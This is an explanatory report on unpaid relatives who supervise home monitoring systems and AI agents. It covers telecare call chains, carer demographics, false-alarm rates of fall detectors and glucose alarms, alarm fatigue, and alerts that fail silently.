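# Untrained relatives as supervisors of home monitoring systems and AI agents

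## Relatives as supervisors of home technology

Many homes contain equipment that monitors someone or acts on that person's behalf, such as an alarm pendant, a glucose sensor, a remotely controlled door lock or an AI system that orders groceries. All of it sometimes goes wrong, and a relative often has to catch the mistake. A relative here is an unpaid family member or close friend who supervises a home system without professional training, including the parent of a child who wears a glucose sensor. The person at home is the supervised person. The relative's task is oversight, which means watching how a system behaves and being able to stop, correct or reverse what it does.

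Suppose a woman is at work at 6:40 pm when she gets an alert on her phone that the sensors in her father's flat have detected no movement in the kitchen since one o'clock. He is 82 and lives alone. He may have fallen in the bathroom, but he may also be asleep in his chair or at a neighbour's, or the kitchen sensor may have a flat battery.

The message helps him only if a series of steps succeeds. Something must have happened (otherwise the alert is a false alarm), and the system must detect it. The alert must reach the daughter's phone. She must notice it, which she will not do if the phone is in a locker, and understand whether it means no movement in the whole flat or only in the one room with a sensor. She must decide whether to ring him, ring a neighbour, leave work or call an ambulance. To act, she needs a neighbour who answers, or a key. Because the steps come in sequence, strength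 at one, such as an excellent fall detector, does not make up for weakness at another, such as a phone left in a locker.

### Four kinds of system

Telecare means alarms and sensors in a home that call for help from a monitoring centre, a relative or both. A monitoring centre is a staffed service that receives the alarms and decides whom to send. East Devon District Council's *How the Home Safeguard system works* describes a typical current service: a pendant for the neck or wrist, and a base unit that connects to the centre through the telephone line. *Caring by Telecare?* (Karlsen, Moe and colleagues, 2018) sorts telecare into generations. The oldest devices are buttons that the user has to press. Later devices are sensors that need no press, like the one in the father's kitchen. The most recent generation, "lifestyle monitoring", sends data to a web portal where carers can keep an eye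 on the person. The portal is useful to a relative only if they remember to look at it.

Remote patient monitoring sends health measurements from the home to someone whose job is to respond to them. For example, the Dexcom G7 is a continuous glucose monitor, a worn sensor that reports glucose every few minutes. With a companion app, it can alert a parent's phone when a child's glucose runs low.

Home automation covers devices such as locks, heating, cameras and smoke alarms that follow set rules to act or send alerts. Much of it was not designed for care. In *How carers can use Amazon Echo and other smart tech*, an October 2026 article for the consumer organisation Which?, Crossland recommends ordinary products to carers, including Hive smart thermostats and the Echo Show 8, a speaker with a screen that can announce when it is time to take tablets. One drawback Crossland lists for the Echo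 Show is that its owner has to learn how to switch off the alerts.

A home AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out steps for a household, such as ordering, paying, messaging or operating devices. One example is Amazon's Alexa+, which can book services and place orders as well as control the lights. Home automation follows rules that somebody set, as a thermostat does, whereas an agent decides which steps to take to reach a goal, such as getting the boiler repaired. The same smart speaker can do either, depending on its software.

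An agent also changes what the daughter has to detect. Telecare equipment reports on the father, but an agent may itself make the mistake that matters, such as paying the wrong firm, and give no sign of it. The stages of her evening still apply, but the alert may be an approval request (a question to a person before an action goes ahead), or there may be no alert.

### How a telecare call travels

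When someone in East Devon presses their pendant alarm, the base unit calls the monitoring centre, and the council promises that an operator will respond within 60 seconds. According to Coventry City Council's *How Telecare works*, control centre staff can see which sensor went off and have details about the person who uses the service. They check whether the person is safe, then decide whether to contact a family member or friend, or the emergency services. A relative who is contacted therefore hears from someone who has already assessed the alarm and can explain what seems to have caused it.

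The council asks little of the daughter in return. Wandsworth Council's *Alarm instructions for carers, responders and family responding to an alarm* tells responders to keep their contact details up to date and to inform the Emergency Response Officers, on a 24-hour number, if they go on holiday or change their mobile phone. It gives another number for concerns about the equipment. If the daughter changes her number and forgets to ring, the centre will find out when it tries to reach her in an emergency.

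Once the call reaches a relative, she may be useful mainly because she has a key. *Advice for keyholders responding to a personal alarm alert*, published by the alarm seller Taking Care, calls the key the most important thing to bring. If the centre has already sent for an ambulance, the keyholder should get there as soon as possible to let the crew in. Staff may also tell her not to move someone who has had a serious fall.

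Some vendors reverse the order. Acticheck's *What is the Fallback Call Response Service* describes a worn alarm that alerts family, friends and neighbours first. A professional response centre takes over only if none of them accepts after two calls and the customer has bought that option. Acticheck's *Using family friends rather than straight to a call response centre* puts the price of the fallback at £50 a year before tax and argues that most people have enough willing helpers nearby. That may be true, but the relative now does the sifting that an operator does in East Devon, and a family that saves the £50 has no professional backup. Many consumer devices, including the sort that sent the kitchen message, also rely on relatives in this way but have no response centre to fall back on.

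### Who the relatives are

No national survey counts people who supervise home systems. The closest measure is the number of unpaid carers, which depends heavily on how the question is worded. The newest American figure comes from *About 3 in 10 Adults Have Provided Unpaid Care to a Friend* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF. In its November survey, 29% of adults said they had given unpaid care in the past year to a friend or family member who needed help because of ageing, disability or a chronic condition. *New Report Reveals Crisis Point for America's 63 million Family Caregivers* (2025), from AARP, the membership organisation for people over 50, puts the share at nearly one adult in four, and 59 million of these carers look after another adult. Parker's *Family Caregiving in an Aging America* (2026), for the Pew Research Center, asked instead whether people considered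 themselves the caregiver of a parent aged 65 or older, and found that only 10% did, with another 3% caring for a spouse or partner of that age.

British figures vary for a similar reason. Centre for Care's *Carers UK State of Caring Conference* (2026) puts the number of carers in the UK at 5.8 million, and the UK government's *Unpaid carers action plan* (2026) puts it at nearly one person in ten. The Scottish Government's *Health and Care Experience Survey 2025 to 2026*, which counted anyone who regularly helps or looks after someone, found 16%. Of these carers, 41% cared for a parent or grandparent and 32% for a spouse or partner.

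The daughter at work is a fairly typical carer. According to the Medicare Rights Center's *As Family Caregiving Grows, So Does the Need for Reform* (2025), the average American carer is 51 years old, 61% are women, and about a quarter look after more than one person. According to Parker, 42% of people caring for an ageing parent regularly manage the parent's health care and 39% the parent's finances, while only 16% regularly help with personal care such as washing and dressing. A home AI agent might take over the paperwork, appointments and bills, so many relatives may soon have to check work that they now do by hand.

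People with less money are also more likely to be carers. Parker found that 39% of lower-income adults with an ageing parent, spouse or partner were carers, against 16% of upper-income adults in the same position. An optional fee for professional backup will therefore fall most often on the families least able to pay it.

The supervised person often cannot reliably confirm whether an alert is true. For example, a father with dementia may not be able to tell his daughter whether he has fallen. Dementia Community's *Findings of latest biennial survey of adult carers in England published* reports that 38.7% of the carers in the official 2025–26 survey look after someone with dementia, up from 36.7% two years earlier. The survey reaches only carers known to their local authority, who probably look after people with greater needs. Even so, AARP finds a memory problem or dementia in nearly one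 in four of the American households where someone cares for a person aged 50 or over.

The share of carers who use remote monitoring rose from 13% in 2020 to 25% in 2025, according to Aging and Health Technology Watch's *Caregiving in the US 2025* (2025), which summarises AARP's national survey. The share is higher among younger carers (30%) than among those over 50 (22%). If the 25% holds for all 59 million Americans who care for an adult, close to 15 million of them receive data from someone else's body or home. This figure is rough because "remote monitoring" can mean anything from a blood pressure cuff to a motion sensor.

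The figures for AI are much less reliable. NORC's *Caregiving in the Digital Age* (2026), a national survey by a research institute at the University of Chicago, found in December 2025 that 48% of unpaid carers used at least one technology to help with care and 7% used "AI agents", with another 10% planning or considering AI tools. In NORC's chart, that category means chat agents like ChatGPT, so the share using an agent that can pay or order things was presumably smaller. Caregiver Action Network's *CIC Survey 2026* (2026) reports that 59% of respondents had tried AI or used it regularly, but the 272 respondents came from an email list, and trying a chatbot once was enough to count. *AI is reshaping caregiving. Some see companionship, others warning signs* (Spruill, 2026) describes a Michigan woman whose husband had cancer and who turned to ChatGPT in the middle of the night with questions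 about his care and her own anger. She was using an AI system for support, and nobody seems to have measured how many relatives supervise one that acts for somebody else.

### Relatives and professionals compared

Operators at a monitoring centre, and the response officers whom some centres send out, also have to judge whether a home system is right. One difference is that they applied for the work and an employer selected them, whereas a relative tends to take on the role because she is family and lives nearby. AARP found that 74% of those who care for someone aged 50 or over live with that person or within 20 minutes of them. Kinship and proximity are sensible grounds for choosing someone who must open a door, but they have little to do with whether she can interpret a sensor reading.

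Professional responders get more training than relatives. The British telecare trade body TSA wrote *A Guide to Responding* (2020) for professionals, and it covers safe handling with lifting equipment and the risk assessment they should make at every call. The daughter may have read only a web page for keyholders. According to AARP, only about a fifth of American carers have had formal training even for medical and nursing tasks.

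Relatives also have limited time for supervision. East Lothian Council's *What is Telecare* describes trained staff who answer alarms around the clock. A centre can manage this because its staff work in shifts, but a relative is always on call. AARP reports that six in ten American carers also have a job, and half of those have had to make changes such as arriving late or leaving early because of caring. Nearly a third of carers are also raising children.

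Professional responders and relatives differ most in handover and written procedure. Camden Council's *Call out procedure*, last updated by the London borough in 2019, lists what the control centre should tell an officer before a visit: the kind of alarm, the circumstances, relevant medical information, any known risks, whether keyholders will be there and how to get in. If a sensor raised the alarm, the officer should also find out its type and location, how many times it went off, whether anyone has spoken to the customer and who is already on the way. The officer records this on a call log. According to Camden Council's *Notifying of your arrival to a customer's residence (emergency visits)*, the officer announces the visit on arrival, sets off the alarm unit, and rings the centre if there is trouble getting in. Officers may not always follow these procedures, but the daughter has none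 to follow. She receives one line of text about a kitchen, must find out everything else herself, and has to arrange her own replacement when she goes on holiday.

A service can also go back through its call log and count the false calls and late arrivals, though it may not do so. The relative gets hardly any feedback of this kind. If she ignores the message and her father turns out to have been asleep, she cannot tell whether she judged well or was lucky. She also sees only one household and might go years without a real emergency to learn from, while an operator who covers thousands of homes will see them regularly.

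The officer earns a wage, while the relative usually loses money. *Family Caregivers Spend $11,508 a Year, AARP Study Finds* (Mehegan and Rainville, 2026) reports that caring costs the average American carer $11,508 of their own money each year, or 31% of household income. In 2021 the figure was $7,242. The difference in liability is less visible until something goes wrong. An employer is normally liable for an officer's mistakes on duty and carries insurance against them. The daughter has no employer, and probably nobody explained what she was taking on when she gave her phone number.

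A relative can be a better supervisor than a professional in some respects. The daughter knows that her father naps after lunch and eats next door on Thursdays, which may be more useful than any procedure for handling the kitchen message. The UK government, writing about hospital discharge, says that families and friends often know the person best. Acticheck adds that people who know the wearer can give an ambulance service better information. The claim is plausible, although Acticheck uses it to sell an alarm.

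Relatives have a motive to care that no employer can supply. YouGov's *The experience of unpaid carers in England* found that 66% of carers said they felt emotionally drained or stressed, yet 68% would rather go on caring than hand their relative over to paid care. Relatives also tend to stay in the role. When AARP surveyed people caring for someone aged 50 or over, they had been doing so for five years on average and were spending 26 hours a week on it. Someone who spends that much time with a person can see them slowly getting worse, which an operator who handles single calls would find hard.

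Despite these strengths, supervising home technology can burden relatives. Karlsen and colleagues interviewed 18 older users of telecare in southern Norway and seven close family members who had an active part in it. The family members reported that the equipment eased their worry for a time. But they also felt more responsible than before, and torn between the older person's wish to stay at home and the strain this put on the family. The sample is a weak basis for generalising, since it includes only seven relatives, all living near their parents or spouses in small municipalities. Still, the same could easily happen elsewhere, because a devoted relative who receives alerts may blame herself for missing one.

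### Alarm fatigue, complacency and skill gap

A relative may miss something for several distinct reasons. Alarm fatigue is a slower, weaker or absent response after many alarms that were false, or that were correct but called for no action. Complacency is checking a system too little because it has usually worked. A skill gap is a lack of the knowledge or practice needed to interpret an alert or an AI agent's action and respond properly.

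The daughter could have any of these problems. If the kitchen message is the fortieth this month and her father was fine the other 39 times, she may swipe it away out of alarm fatigue. If the app has given no trouble for a year, she may have grown complacent and not opened it since spring, so she does not know that the sensor stopped working in June. Complacency does harm when there is no alert to prompt her. Or she may read the message at once and with full attention, but take it to mean that nothing has moved anywhere in the flat, because she does not know what the sensor covers and may well not have known when it was installed.

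These problems need different remedies, which can conflict. Explaining the sensor to her would help with the last problem but do little about forty pointless messages. Sending fewer messages should help with fatigue, but it would also give her less reason to look at the system.

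## False alarms and alarm fatigue

The daughter's fortieth message this month is easy to ignore because nothing was wrong the other 39 times. How often an alert is worth reading depends on the equipment, but also on how often anything happens to her father. The measure that combines the two is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that report a real event. Let r be the number of real events a day, s the sensitivity (the share of those events that the system detects) and f the number of false alarms a day. The system then sends rs true alerts and f false ones each day, so:

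positive predictive value = rs / (rs + f)

In an invented example, the father has one serious fall every 100 days, and his detector catches 90% of them but also gives one false alarm a week. Then r is 0.01, s is 0.9 and f is one-seventh, or about 0.143. True alerts average 0.009 a day and all alerts about 0.152, so over 1,000 days the daughter would get roughly 152 alerts, of which nine, or about 6%, would be for real falls. With one false alarm a month, that share would rise to about 21%.

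Raising the detector's sensitivity barely increases the share of alerts that are real. If it caught every fall but still gave one false alarm a week, only 6.5% of alerts would be real. For half of the alerts to be real, false alarms would have to be as rare as detected falls, about one every 111 days.

The share of alarms that are real depends as much on how often the father falls as on the detector. If he fell only once a year, a weekly false alarm would bring that share down to 1.7%. A family that buys a detector as a precaution, for someone who has hardly ever fallen, should therefore expect nearly all of its alarms to be false. The formula applies to any rare event, and a relative may tire of an AI agent's approval requests for the same reason.

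### Fall detectors outside the laboratory

Developers have mostly tested fall detectors on healthy young volunteers who fall on purpose. *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology* (Broadley, Klenk and colleagues, 2018) explains why these tests overstate how well the detectors work. The volunteer expects the fall and knows it is safe, so the reflexes that would soften a real fall probably do not come into play, and the body moves differently. When researchers ran 13 published detection methods on data from real falls, the methods detected 57% of the falls on average, compared with 91% in the original simulations.

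Developers keep using simulations because real falls are slow to collect. At one fall per person every three years, recording 100 falls would take about 100,000 days. The 22 real-world evaluations that Broadley and colleagues reviewed had a median of only nine participants. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia*, a scoping review, found that developers had validated most wearable systems on healthy volunteers who simulated falls, not on people with dementia. *Enhancing Real-World Fall Detection Using Commodity Devices* (Yasmin, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on stored data perform notably worse on live data from phones and watches.

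Published accuracy figures can also mislead a family. Researchers often report specificity, the share of non-events that a detector correctly ignores. A day contains so many moments without a fall that a detector with close to 100% specificity can still raise frequent false alarms. *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning* describes a method with 95.5% specificity, which would be nearly optimal in several other fields but here meant more than five false alarms an hour. Even the most promising method in that study produced one every two hours.

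Specificity also depends on what researchers count as a non-event. It is higher if they count every minute separately than if they count only sudden movements. *Real-World Accuracy of Wearable Activity Trackers for Detecting Medical Conditions* pools studies of wearables in everyday use and reports 81.9% sensitivity and 62.5% specificity for falls. Those two figures are not enough to calculate how many false alarms to expect each week. A few studies report the number of false alarms per day or week, which is more useful.

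*Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Fall Detection Device* (Chaudhuri, 2015) reports the worst result. Eighteen older adults used wearable detectors on their own for up to four months. The detectors raised 84 false alarms and one alarm for a real fall, a positive predictive value of just over 1%. Ten of the 18 participants left the study early, though not necessarily because of the alarms.

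*Sensitivity and false alarm rate of a fall sensor* (Kangas, Korpelainen and colleagues, 2014) draws on 15,500 hours of data from 16 older people. The sensor detected 12 of 15 falls but gave 0.049 false alarms per hour of use. That comes to about 760 in all, or more than 60 for each fall it detected. A small change to the analysis halved the rate to one false alarm per 40 hours, which would still mean about four a week for someone who wore the sensor day and night.

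Two systems for younger groups with a high risk of falling did no better. *Digital remote monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis* describes one that combined wearable sensors with wireless beacons around the home. It detected 92% of falls and gave 0.65 false alarms a day, or four to five a week. *Fall Detection in Individuals With Lower Limb Amputations Using Mobile Phones* reports on three people who carried a phone in a pocket for two to seven days. With the detector set to catch 90% of falls, they had 1.0, 4.6 and 1.1 false alarms a day. A simpler detection method gave the second person 357 a day and the other two fewer than five, so an average rate may be a poor guide to how many false alarms a family will get in their own home.

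By far the best figures are those of Scheurer, Koch and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Technical Validation of the AIDE-MOI Fall Detection Algorithm*. They fixed a small sensor to the torsos of 20 people with a high risk of falling, whose average age was 86. The first version of the software, built on simulated falls by young people, detected 3 of the 11 falls that the sensor recorded and gave 29 false alarms. The researchers used these data to rewrite it. The second version detected 16 of 20 falls with only 12 false alarms, or 0.17 per person per week, so 57% of its alarms were real. (Staff had noted three more falls that the sensor never recorded.)

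Much of that 57% is due to how often the wearers fell. Participants in the second phase had a recorded fall about once every four weeks, far more often than the father in the example. To compare the detectors fairly, the last column of the table applies the formula to someone who falls once in 100 days and wears the device all the time.

| Detector | Sensitivity | False alarms per week | Share of alarms that would be real |
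|---|---|---|---|
| Kangas and colleagues | 80% | 8.2 | 0.7% |
| *Digital remote monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis* | 92% | 4.6 | 1.4% |
| *Fall Detection in Individuals With Lower Limb Amputations Using Mobile Phones* | 90% | 7 to 32 | 0.2% to 0.9% |
| Scheurer and colleagues, first version | 27% | 0.43 | 4% |
| Scheurer and colleagues, second version | 80% | 0.17 | 25% |

By this estimate, three out of four alarms from the best detector would be false if the father wore it. Scheurer and colleagues consider 0.17 false alarms a week too many for private homes. Staff can quickly check on a resident in a care home, where 19 of their 20 participants lived, but a relative may have to travel a long way to a private home to find that nothing has happened.

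These studies are small, and most of the devices were prototypes. Commercial detectors may have improved since, so a current product could do better than any in the table. A family could judge that only from the product's false-alarm rate in ordinary homes, not from its sensitivity in a laboratory.

### Thresholds and filters

Any device that turns a continuous measurement into an alarm needs a threshold, so its false-alarm rate is partly a choice. A threshold that catches more real events usually causes more false alarms too. The manufacturer normally chooses the threshold for a fall sensor, but a parent whose child wears a continuous glucose monitor can often set it in an app, and so has to make the trade-off themselves.

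A parent might set a child's low-glucose alarm at 80 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), although only readings under 70 count as low. If the child's glucose drops to 78 at two in the morning, the alarm wakes the parent. If glucose is falling fast, the parent gains a few minutes to give the child juice, but if it levels off at 76, the parent has got up for nothing. Setting the alarm at 70 would avoid that unnecessary awakening but delay the warning when glucose keeps falling.

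The needless awakening at 76 is a nuisance alarm, since the reading was correct. Glucose monitors also give false alarms, in which the reading is wrong. *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit* (Giza, Kotanidou and colleagues, 2025), a review of 30 studies of children and adolescents with type 1 diabetes and their parents, describes a common cause. When a child sleeps on the sensor, the pressure lowers the glucose in the fluid around its tip, and the monitor reports a false low. To tell this from a real low, the parent has to go to the child's room and perhaps prick the child's finger.

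Clinicians disagree about where to set the alarm thresholds. Some tell families to choose extreme values, so that the phone rings only for serious highs and lows. Others prefer a fairly high setting for the low alarm, because it detects and predicts more episodes. Giza and colleagues recommend starting with extreme values and tightening them as the child's glucose control improves, because a sensitive alarm achieves little if the family ignores it. But they also report that 75 mg/dL is the best low-alarm setting for keeping a child below range less than 1% of the time, which suggests that the loosest settings carry some medical risk.

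Tighter glucose targets would cause more alarms. Doctors commonly aim to keep glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL more than 70% of the time, and some now propose lowering the upper limit to 140. Scheinker and Maahs (2025), in *Time in Tight Range for Patients With Type 1 Diabetes*, estimated the effect on high-glucose alarms. Using 198,865 days of glucose readings from 493 patients in four trials, they counted a hypothetical alarm whenever one reading was under the limit and the next was over it. With a limit of 180, the median patient would have had 2.1 to 2.6 alarms a day, depending on the trial. With a limit of 140, the median patient would have had 2.5 to 3.2, an increase of 22 to 41%.

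Some of these alarms come from readings that hover around the limit. If a child's glucose goes 138, 142, 139, 143, it rises above 140 twice in a quarter of an hour, and the parent gets two alarms although the level has barely changed. Scheinker and Maahs therefore tried a filter that requires three consecutive readings below the limit followed by three above it. The readings in this example would not trigger an alarm. With the filter, the tighter limit of 140 produced at most 12% more alarms than the ordinary limit of 180 did without it. This comparison slightly favours the tighter limit, because the filter would presumably have reduced the alarms at 180 as well.

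The filter delays alarms. The sensors in these trials took a reading every five minutes, so an alarm that requires three readings sounds ten minutes later than one that requires only the first. High glucose usually does harm slowly, so ten minutes may not matter much, but a parent would have more reason to object to the same delay on a low-glucose alarm. Scheinker and Maahs worked only from stored readings and say the next step is to find out what patients think of such delays.

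Other filters have smaller drawbacks. Scheurer and colleagues added a temperature check that switches off fall detection when the sensor is at 27°C or below, assuming that it is then lying on a table and not worn on the skin. This should prevent false alarms from dropping the sensor, without slowing the response to a fall. They acknowledge that it could fail in a heatwave. Still, extra information about the situation can remove false alarms that adjusting the threshold could not remove without also losing real ones.

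### How relatives respond

In Kaylor and Morrow's *Alarm fatigue and sleep deprivation in carers of children* (2022), an online survey of 205 parents and other carers, 26% agreed that they become indifferent to glucose alarms that go off repeatedly, and 71% said that they check on the child as soon as they hear an alarm. Giza and colleagues report that about a quarter of parents admit to not responding to repeated alarms. That figure appears to come from this survey, but a parent can feel indifferent to an alarm and still get up.

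Other answers suggest that parents limit how much attention they give to alarms. Some 44% said they respond immediately only to very high or very low alarms, and 31% change the settings to reduce the number of alarms at certain times. Only 13% turn some alarms off at night so that they or the child can have peace. These answers are self-reported, and Kaylor and Morrow recruited respondents mainly through Facebook support groups. Parents who join such groups may be having a harder time than most. But few parents like to admit, even anonymously, that they ignored an alarm about their child.

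Estimates of how common alarm fatigue is vary so much that an average would mean little. Giza and colleagues found three studies that detected none, several that put it between 26 and 50%, and one on parents' sleep that put it at 60%. Two of the three studies that detected none were interviews with only 12 and 15 people, and the 60% comes from a study of 20 parents and 16 children. Researchers also used the term for different things, from annoyance to giving up the device. Of the 30 studies, 13 included only the young patients, not their parents.

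The proportion of people who stopped using their equipment ranges from 12 to 62% and is no easier to interpret. The 62% comes from 26 young users of an early automated insulin pump. They gave up its automatic mode within a year because of problems with the sensor, and alarms were only one of those problems. In another of the reviewed studies, half of those who had abandoned their glucose monitor blamed too many alarms. This links alarms to quitting more directly, although people who have already quit may give the most obvious reason.

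The effect on parents' sleep is better documented. In one survey that Giza and colleagues include, 73% of parents said that diabetes technology woke them, and more than half of those parents were woken at least four times a week. Alarms were one of the main reasons. In Kaylor and Morrow's sample, about 70% of parents rated their sleep as fairly bad or very bad, and roughly one in five had trouble staying awake while driving, eating or socialising at least once or twice a week. Neither survey shows how the same parents would have slept without the monitor, and many would have got up to prick the child's finger before they had one.

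A few studies measured sleep or behaviour directly, and their results vary more. Giza and colleagues cite one that tracked sleep with a movement sensor worn on the body (actigraphy) and found that glucose alarms did not worsen sleep for children or parents. *Fear of hypoglycemia and sleep in children with type 1 diabetes* compared two combinations of pump and glucose sensor and found that parents got out of bed about 0.6 times a night with either. In another study in the review, however, device records showed that young people's night alarms increased over the first two weeks after they started on an automated pump, and that their use of the automatic mode and the sensor then declined steadily.

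Giza and colleagues also report that parents wake to only 37% of night alarms. They do not explain how they counted the awakenings, but the figure seems to describe what parents did rather than what they remembered. The missed alarms may have little to do with worn-out patience, since parents could also sleep through an alarm because they were exhausted or had left the phone in another room. *Intermittently Scanned and Continuous Glucose Monitor Systems*, a review of psychological outcomes, describes parents who were annoyed by repeated night alarms, though most of them wanted the alarms to be louder.

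Families can also stop using a monitor altogether. *Sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP)* (Lutz, Becker and colleagues, 2026) analysed questionnaires from 498 families of children with epilepsy at a Berlin hospital. In rare cases, a seizure at night can be fatal. To alert them to seizures, 46% of the families had a device, such as a pulse oximeter or an armband that detects abnormal movement and changes in heart rate. Some did not use it. The most common reason was false alarms (28%), followed by children not tolerating the device (25%). Another 7% said that it did not detect seizures reliably.

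Lutz and colleagues state that about a third of respondents left the device unused, but their figures for each type of device are between 10.5 and 13.3%, so the true share is unclear. It is also uncertain what these families lose, because no study has shown that night-time monitoring prevents such deaths. But all of them had made the effort to get a monitor, some after a dispute with their insurer, so the false alarms must have been bad enough to outweigh a serious fear.

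Smoke alarms are the most familiar example of alarm fatigue. After enough false alarms from cooking, someone takes the battery out, usually meaning to put it back. A relative who ignores one message from a monitoring system can still respond to the next, but a household that leaves the battery out will get no further warnings from the alarm, even if there is a real fire.

### Why people stop responding

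The oldest explanation of alarm fatigue is the cry-wolf effect, in which repeated false alarms make people distrust the system and disregard it even when the emergency is real. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) gives this explanation in a review of 32 publications, nearly all about hospital staff. It adds that too many true alarms can also cause fatigue, which distrust alone would not explain. For example, a nurse who hears a correct but trivial alarm every few minutes may stop noticing it even though she has no reason to doubt the monitor.

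Direct observation is scarce in hospitals too. Michels and colleagues found that most studies measured alarm fatigue with questionnaires, while only six observed or measured something directly, such as how quickly staff responded. Two more used laboratory tasks. In one, participants had to respond to real alarms and ignore false ones while doing a memory task, a design that can distinguish slow responses from resentful ones. Nobody seems to have tried it with relatives, whose competing tasks would be everyday ones such as washing up or driving home.

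Alternatively, people may match their response rate to the reliability of the alarm, so that someone who has learned that one alarm in five is real answers about one in five. This works badly if she cannot tell which alarms are real. In the version of the invented example where 21% of alerts are true, a daughter who answers 21% of them at random will respond to about 19% of her father's falls, because the detector misses a tenth of them. If she answers every alert, she will respond to 90%. To find out whether relatives behave like this, researchers would need a record of every alert, whether it was true and what the relative did about it. None of the studies of families described here has such a record.

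Matching makes more sense when an alert gives some clue about whether it needs a response. A parent who sees a reading of 50 mg/dL has much more reason to get up than one who sees 69. The 44% in Kaylor and Morrow's survey who respond at once only to extreme readings may be using this information, and it would be harsh to call that fatigue. The kitchen message gives the daughter no such clue, since it is the same whether her father is on the floor or next door.

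The time each check takes probably matters at least as much as trust. At a positive predictive value of 6%, the daughter has to check about 17 alerts for every real fall. If each check is a two-minute phone call, that is 34 minutes, which almost anyone would spend to keep a parent from lying on the floor overnight. If each check is a 40-minute round trip, the total is more than 11 hours, some of it during the working day. She might trust the alarm equally in both cases and still stop making the trip. This is why Scheurer and colleagues could accept the same false-alarm rate in a care home and reject it in a private home.

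Even a poor alarm can be tolerable if it is quick to check. Cook, Gringras and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine mothers of children with epilepsy for *‘No one's ever said anything about sleep’*. One had a movement alarm that went off quite often because her son slept restlessly. She would look at a video monitor and see that he was only turning over, and she went to his room only if she could not see him properly. The alarm was surely wrong most of the time, but she said it had made her confident that she would not miss a seizure.

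These explanations are hard to tell apart from survey answers, and more than one may apply to the same person. They do lead to different remedies. If distrust is the problem, the system has to become more accurate, and the relative then needs time to discover that it has. If effort is the problem, a camera or a neighbour with a key could help at once, even with an alarm that is no more accurate than before. (A camera in the father's flat would also intrude on him, which a phone call does not.)

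### Reassurance from alarms

Many families are glad of their alarms, including some who complain about them. *Patients' and caregivers' experiences of using continuous glucose monitoring* (Lawton, Blackburn and colleagues, 2018) reports one parent's account of an alarm that sounded at about eleven at night, a time when their young child had never had low glucose before. The child's glucose had dropped to 2.2 mmol/L (about 40 mg/dL). The parent had not been due to test until midnight and believed the child could have died or gone into a coma by then. One such night would probably outweigh months of needless awakenings. The paper also reports that some children switched off their alarms at school because the noise drew attention to them.

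*Experiences of Young People and Their Caregivers of Using Technology*, a systematic review, also found mixed views of glucose alarms across several studies. Some parents and young people felt safer with the alarms, especially at night, and a few called them the best thing about the device. Others found them a burden, and in one of the reviewed reports alarm fatigue was the most common barrier to using a monitor among adolescents. This evidence also comes from interviews and questionnaires, so it shows that people value alarms but not whether they respond to them. A parent may sleep better knowing that the phone would ring, even if it then fails to wake them.

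This relief helps explain why more alerts do not always make relatives unhappier. Zmora, Finlay and colleagues (2019), in *CAREGIVER RESPONSES TO REMOTE ACTIVITY MONITOR ALERTS OF PERSONS WITH DEMENTIA*, followed 62 people who cared for someone with dementia and had an activity-monitoring system at home. The number of alerts fell over the first six months. The number of alerts was not associated with how usable the carers found the system, or with their distress, confidence or sense of competence. Of the carers' comments, 28% were positive and 38% were negative, with complaints about false alarms, accidental triggers and lost sleep.

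The alert counts are better than most evidence on relatives because they do not depend on anyone's memory. But they record only the alerts the system sent, not how the carers responded. A falling count could mean that the families had adjusted the settings well, that the person with dementia was moving about less, or that someone had unplugged a sensor.

*Dementia caregivers' experiences and reactions to remote activity monitoring system alerts* (Zmora et al., 2021) found that carers who received more alerts in the first month rated the system modestly higher, although earlier analyses had found only limited effects on the carers themselves. Interviews suggested that usefulness, accuracy and the way an alert arrived all mattered. One plausible reason for the higher ratings is that early alerts show a new owner that the equipment works. A mother in the study by Cook and colleagues said that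 her new seizure monitor had "not proved itself" to her after two weeks in which her daughter had not had the kind of seizure it detects.

The association could also arise because carers whose relative was often up at night received more alerts and had more use for the system in the first place. A count of alerts cannot separate this effect from any benefit of the alerts themselves.

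## Alerts that never arrive

On most evenings the daughter gets no message about her father's flat. She is usually right to take that as good news, but she would also get no message if the kitchen sensor had lost power, his broadband were down or the app were muted on her phone. A fault like this is a silent failure. It stops alerts without warning, so it looks like an uneventful day. Staff at a telecare service can check on a screen which alarm units are still in contact, but the daughter has only her phone, which may be the part that has failed.

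In the earlier invented example, the father falls once in 100 days and his detector catches 90% of falls. On a day with no alert, the chance that he has fallen without her knowing is roughly 1 in 1,000 if the detector works and 1 in 100 if it has stopped working. She cannot tell from the lack of an alert which figure applies.

A long silence eventually becomes suspicious, and it does so sooner when a detector gives false alarms. If alerts come at random, at an average rate of a per day, the chance of getting none in t days is e^(−at), which drops to 5% when t is about 3/a. With one false alarm a week, a is 0.152, so 20 days without an alert would be reason to check the detector. With one a month, it would take about 71 days. If the detector never gave a false alarm, it could be silent for 333 days before the daughter had the same reason to doubt it. The fewer false alarms a detector gives,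 the more she needs some other sign that it is working.

### From sensor to ear

An alert passes through equipment owned by several different parties. The simplest faults happen at the sensor, where a battery runs down or someone pulls out a plug. *Remote activity monitoring for family caregivers of persons living with dementia* (Gaugler, Zmora and colleagues, 2021) quotes a carer who arrived to find that the person she looked after had unplugged the system, apparently without understanding what it did.

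According to Camden Council's *Telephone line disconnection alerts*, a telecare hub (the base unit) that loses its telephone line gives a regular tone and a blinking light because it cannot report the fault over that line. These signals help only if someone in the room notices them and knows whom to call.

A hub that relies on home broadband also needs the router to have power. TSA's *Digital Social Alarm Protocol Guidance* notes that the alarm unit must run for at least 24 hours on battery, but that routers have no battery as standard. The batteries that some phone companies give vulnerable customers last an hour at most. In a longer power cut, the father's alarm unit would still be running but could not reach anyone.

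A phone company can cut the connection. While switching its UK customers from analogue to digital landlines, Virgin Media disconnected telecare users who had not engaged with the process. Ofcom (2025), the communications regulator, fined the company £23.8 million for failures between August 2022 and December 2023. It found that the disconnections had put thousands of vulnerable people at direct risk, because their alarms could not reach a monitoring centre. Virgin Media has since contacted 42,991 telecare customers to help them switch, and it now keeps trying to reach those who do not respond.

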